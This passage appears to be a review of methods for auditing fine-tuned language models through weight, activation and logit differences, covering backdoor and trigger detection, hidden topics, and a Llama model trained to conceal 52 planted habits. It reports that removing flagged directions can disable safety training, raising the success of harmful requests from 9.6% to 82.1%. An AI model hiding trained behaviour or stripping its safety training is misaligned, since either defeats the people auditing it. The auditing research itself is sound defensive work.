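If a new conversation is like the $n-1$ before it, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%. Measured false-alarm rates were lower, probably because the same unusual conversations set records in many directions and because the program ignores records broken by very small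 amounts.

The table shows how often the monitor caught a trigger or a question about "unlearned" topics, which fine-tuning was meant to make a model forget or refuse to discuss.

| Fine-tuning | Cases flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank adapter, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, low-rank adapter, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
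| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Blocking of harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93 to 100%, a range that excludes the adapter with multiple triggers. They attribute its lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, the rate for complete conversations rose only to 69.7%.

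WeightWatch still clearly outperformed the other methods. On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, it detected 98.7 to 100% of triggers. BEAT, which uses only a model's answers, detected between 0.3 and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. A simpler method that measures the total difference between the two models' internal values detected between 11.5 and 97.4%. Subtracting the starting weights was also important. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition directly to the final weights, detection ranged from perfect for some models to almost random for others.

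The directions can also be used to change behaviour. Removing a flagged direction from the internal values suppresses what the update adds there. For the model trained to block harmful content, this intervention and a short addition to the prompt together raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour rather than merely accompany it, but an attacker could also use the method to disable safety training.

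WeightWatch can detect a trigger only when someone uses it, and it counts a trigger as normal if the trigger already appears in the ordinary conversations that set its normal range. Finding no direction that matches a topic is also weak evidence that the topic was absent from the training data. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the sampled fine-tuning data for an older OLMo model, but none of the descriptions of the model's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

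### Training a model to describe its own update

A reader still has to interpret a list of directions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

The researchers first made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a small weight change that gave it a hidden favourite topic. One version kept mentioning basketball, but only if the user's message began with a certain code. Because the researchers knew every topic, they could use 4,660 of these versions as training examples. They added the same adapter to each one, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the adapter until the answers were right. They used the other 100 versions for testing.

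With an adapter $A$ added, a layer computes $(W + \Delta W + A)h$. The adapter does not receive $\Delta W$ as a list of numbers, so it has to make the effects of $\Delta W$ on the internal values show up in the answer. A language model then graded each answer from 1 to 5.

| Trigger in the test models | Direct question, no adapter | 20 ordinary questions, no adapter | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start, as in training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
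| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

DIT identified the topics without being given the triggers, even for kinds of trigger absent from its training. It did about as well as asking the model 20 questions that each contained the correct trigger. A second adapter learned to state the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and did so better than asking the model directly or summarizing stories the model wrote.

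The method's weakness is that each adapter must be trained for the kind of change it will describe. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for news headlines, and the reverse was also true. The topic adapter, trained only on rank-one changes, worked well on larger low-rank changes and on a Gemma model with all its weights trained, but less well on a Qwen model trained that way. Goel and colleagues also built the test models the same way as the training models, giving each a single hidden topic. A real fine-tuned model may have changed in hundreds of ways, and a fluent answer about one of them would not show that the others are harmless.

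### Comparing activations or logits

Another approach is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their internal values. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 random web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer values across all the pages.

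One technique for interpreting the averages converts an average into a list of related words. A second adds a multiple of the average to the model's internal values as the model writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipes in response to unrelated requests.

The researchers tested whether this information helps an auditor by giving it to GPT-5 and asking what each of 33 models had been trained to do. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant GPT-5 had identified the general subject or purpose, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

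| Information given to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues argue that these models were unrealistically easy to read because each had trained on a single narrow subject. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring baking, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the average difference from the internal values, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, but two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias were a form of overfitting.

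Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the trace, even at one ordinary document for every ten about the subject. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace. A method that works on narrow test cases may therefore fail on the models people use.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare logits instead. They run both models on about 1,000 texts and look at the first 30 positions in each text. At every position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then find the tokens that appear in the most lists. The comparison uses all the logits, so it can detect a rise in a word's logit even if the word is still far too improbable for the model to write. The method needs no access to weights or internal values, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

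This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. GPT-5 also received better grades when it used these words.

A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 planted habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The model had also been trained to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found words connected with at least a third of the habits, including "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages. The words they found depended on the text they used. With Spanish or multilingual text, they found colour words, which matched a habit that applied only to answers in Spanish.

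The list can help an auditor decide what to test, but it doesn't identify the model's habits. The researchers already knew the 52 habits when they matched them with words. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" near the top of the list would know to test the model's Kotlin code, but wouldn't know that the model avoids a particular feature of the language. Words such as "math" and "Tech", which also count as matches, would help even less.

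The methods therefore suit different situations, and their success rates measure different things.

| Method | What it needs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Both sets of weights, ordinary conversations | Catching a trigger when someone uses it | Cannot reveal a trigger that nobody uses |
| DIT | The changed model, thousands of labelled examples | Naming a hidden topic of a known kind | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of change |
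| Activation differences | Both models' internal values, any text | Identifying narrow fine-tuning | Fades when the training data is mixed |
| Logit differences | Both models' logits, any text | Finding words to investigate | Missed up to two thirds of the planted habits |

### Reading one layer step by step

Suppose a reader wants to know how fine-tuning on mathematics changed one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a language model. The measurements in this example are invented but consistent with one another.

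The reader subtracts the starting matrix $W_0$ from the trained matrix $W$ to get the update $\Delta W$. The entry size is 0.02 for $W_0$ and 0.0001 for $\Delta W$, so the two matrices have Frobenius norms of 82 and 0.41, a relative change of 0.5%. Such a small distance confirms that nobody has shuffled or rescaled the matrix. The subtraction shows how much the stored weights changed, but not whether the change affects anything.

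The spectral norm is 8 for $W_0$ and 0.2 for the update $\Delta W$, a relative change of 2.5%. Independent random changes with an entry size of 0.0001 would have a spectral norm of about 0.013. The update has about 16 times that norm and a stable rank of about 4, so its changes are strongly coordinated.

The update's spectral norm, 0.2, also limits how much it can change the layer's output. If the vectors entering the layer have length 64, the update can add a vector of length at most 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 to the output. If the original outputs have a length of about 80, that is at most 16% of their length. The limit holds for every input of length 64, including one that contains a secret trigger. But it applies only to this matrix, and later layers could amplify even a small change.

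To find out which inputs the update responds to, the reader runs some text through the model, records the vectors $h$ that enter the layer, and computes $\Delta W h$.

| Text | Average length of $\Delta W h$ | Share of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.8 | 1% |
| Mathematics problems | 8 | 10% |
| Either, if the update were random | 0.41 | 0.5% |

The update clearly responds more to mathematics than to general text. But it may not help the model solve problems, because later layers might not use the added vector or might cancel it. The update may also respond strongly to some other kind of text that the reader didn't try.

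A reader can test whether the response matters by replacing the matrix with $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ and varying $c$, while leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. Suppose the model solves 60% of 1,000 problems at $c = 1$, 56% at $c = 0.5$ and 52% at $c = 0$. The 8-point drop is more than three times its standard error of about 2.2 points. Suppose also that the model scores 52% with a control update that has the same singular values but random directions. These results would show that the trained model relies on this particular update, and that an equally large change in random directions does not have the same effect.

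Adding only $\Delta W$ to the original model tests instead whether the update is enough by itself. Suppose it raises the original model's score from 40% to 41%. The update then contributes 8 points in the trained model but only 1 point alone, so it depends on changes in other layers. The attention heads that passed on a signal in the Llama models behaved similarly.

If training has changed two layers so that each performs the same function, undoing the change in either one may have no effect on the network's behaviour, because the other layer compensates. A reader who tested the changes one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither matters. Undoing both together would reveal the mistake.
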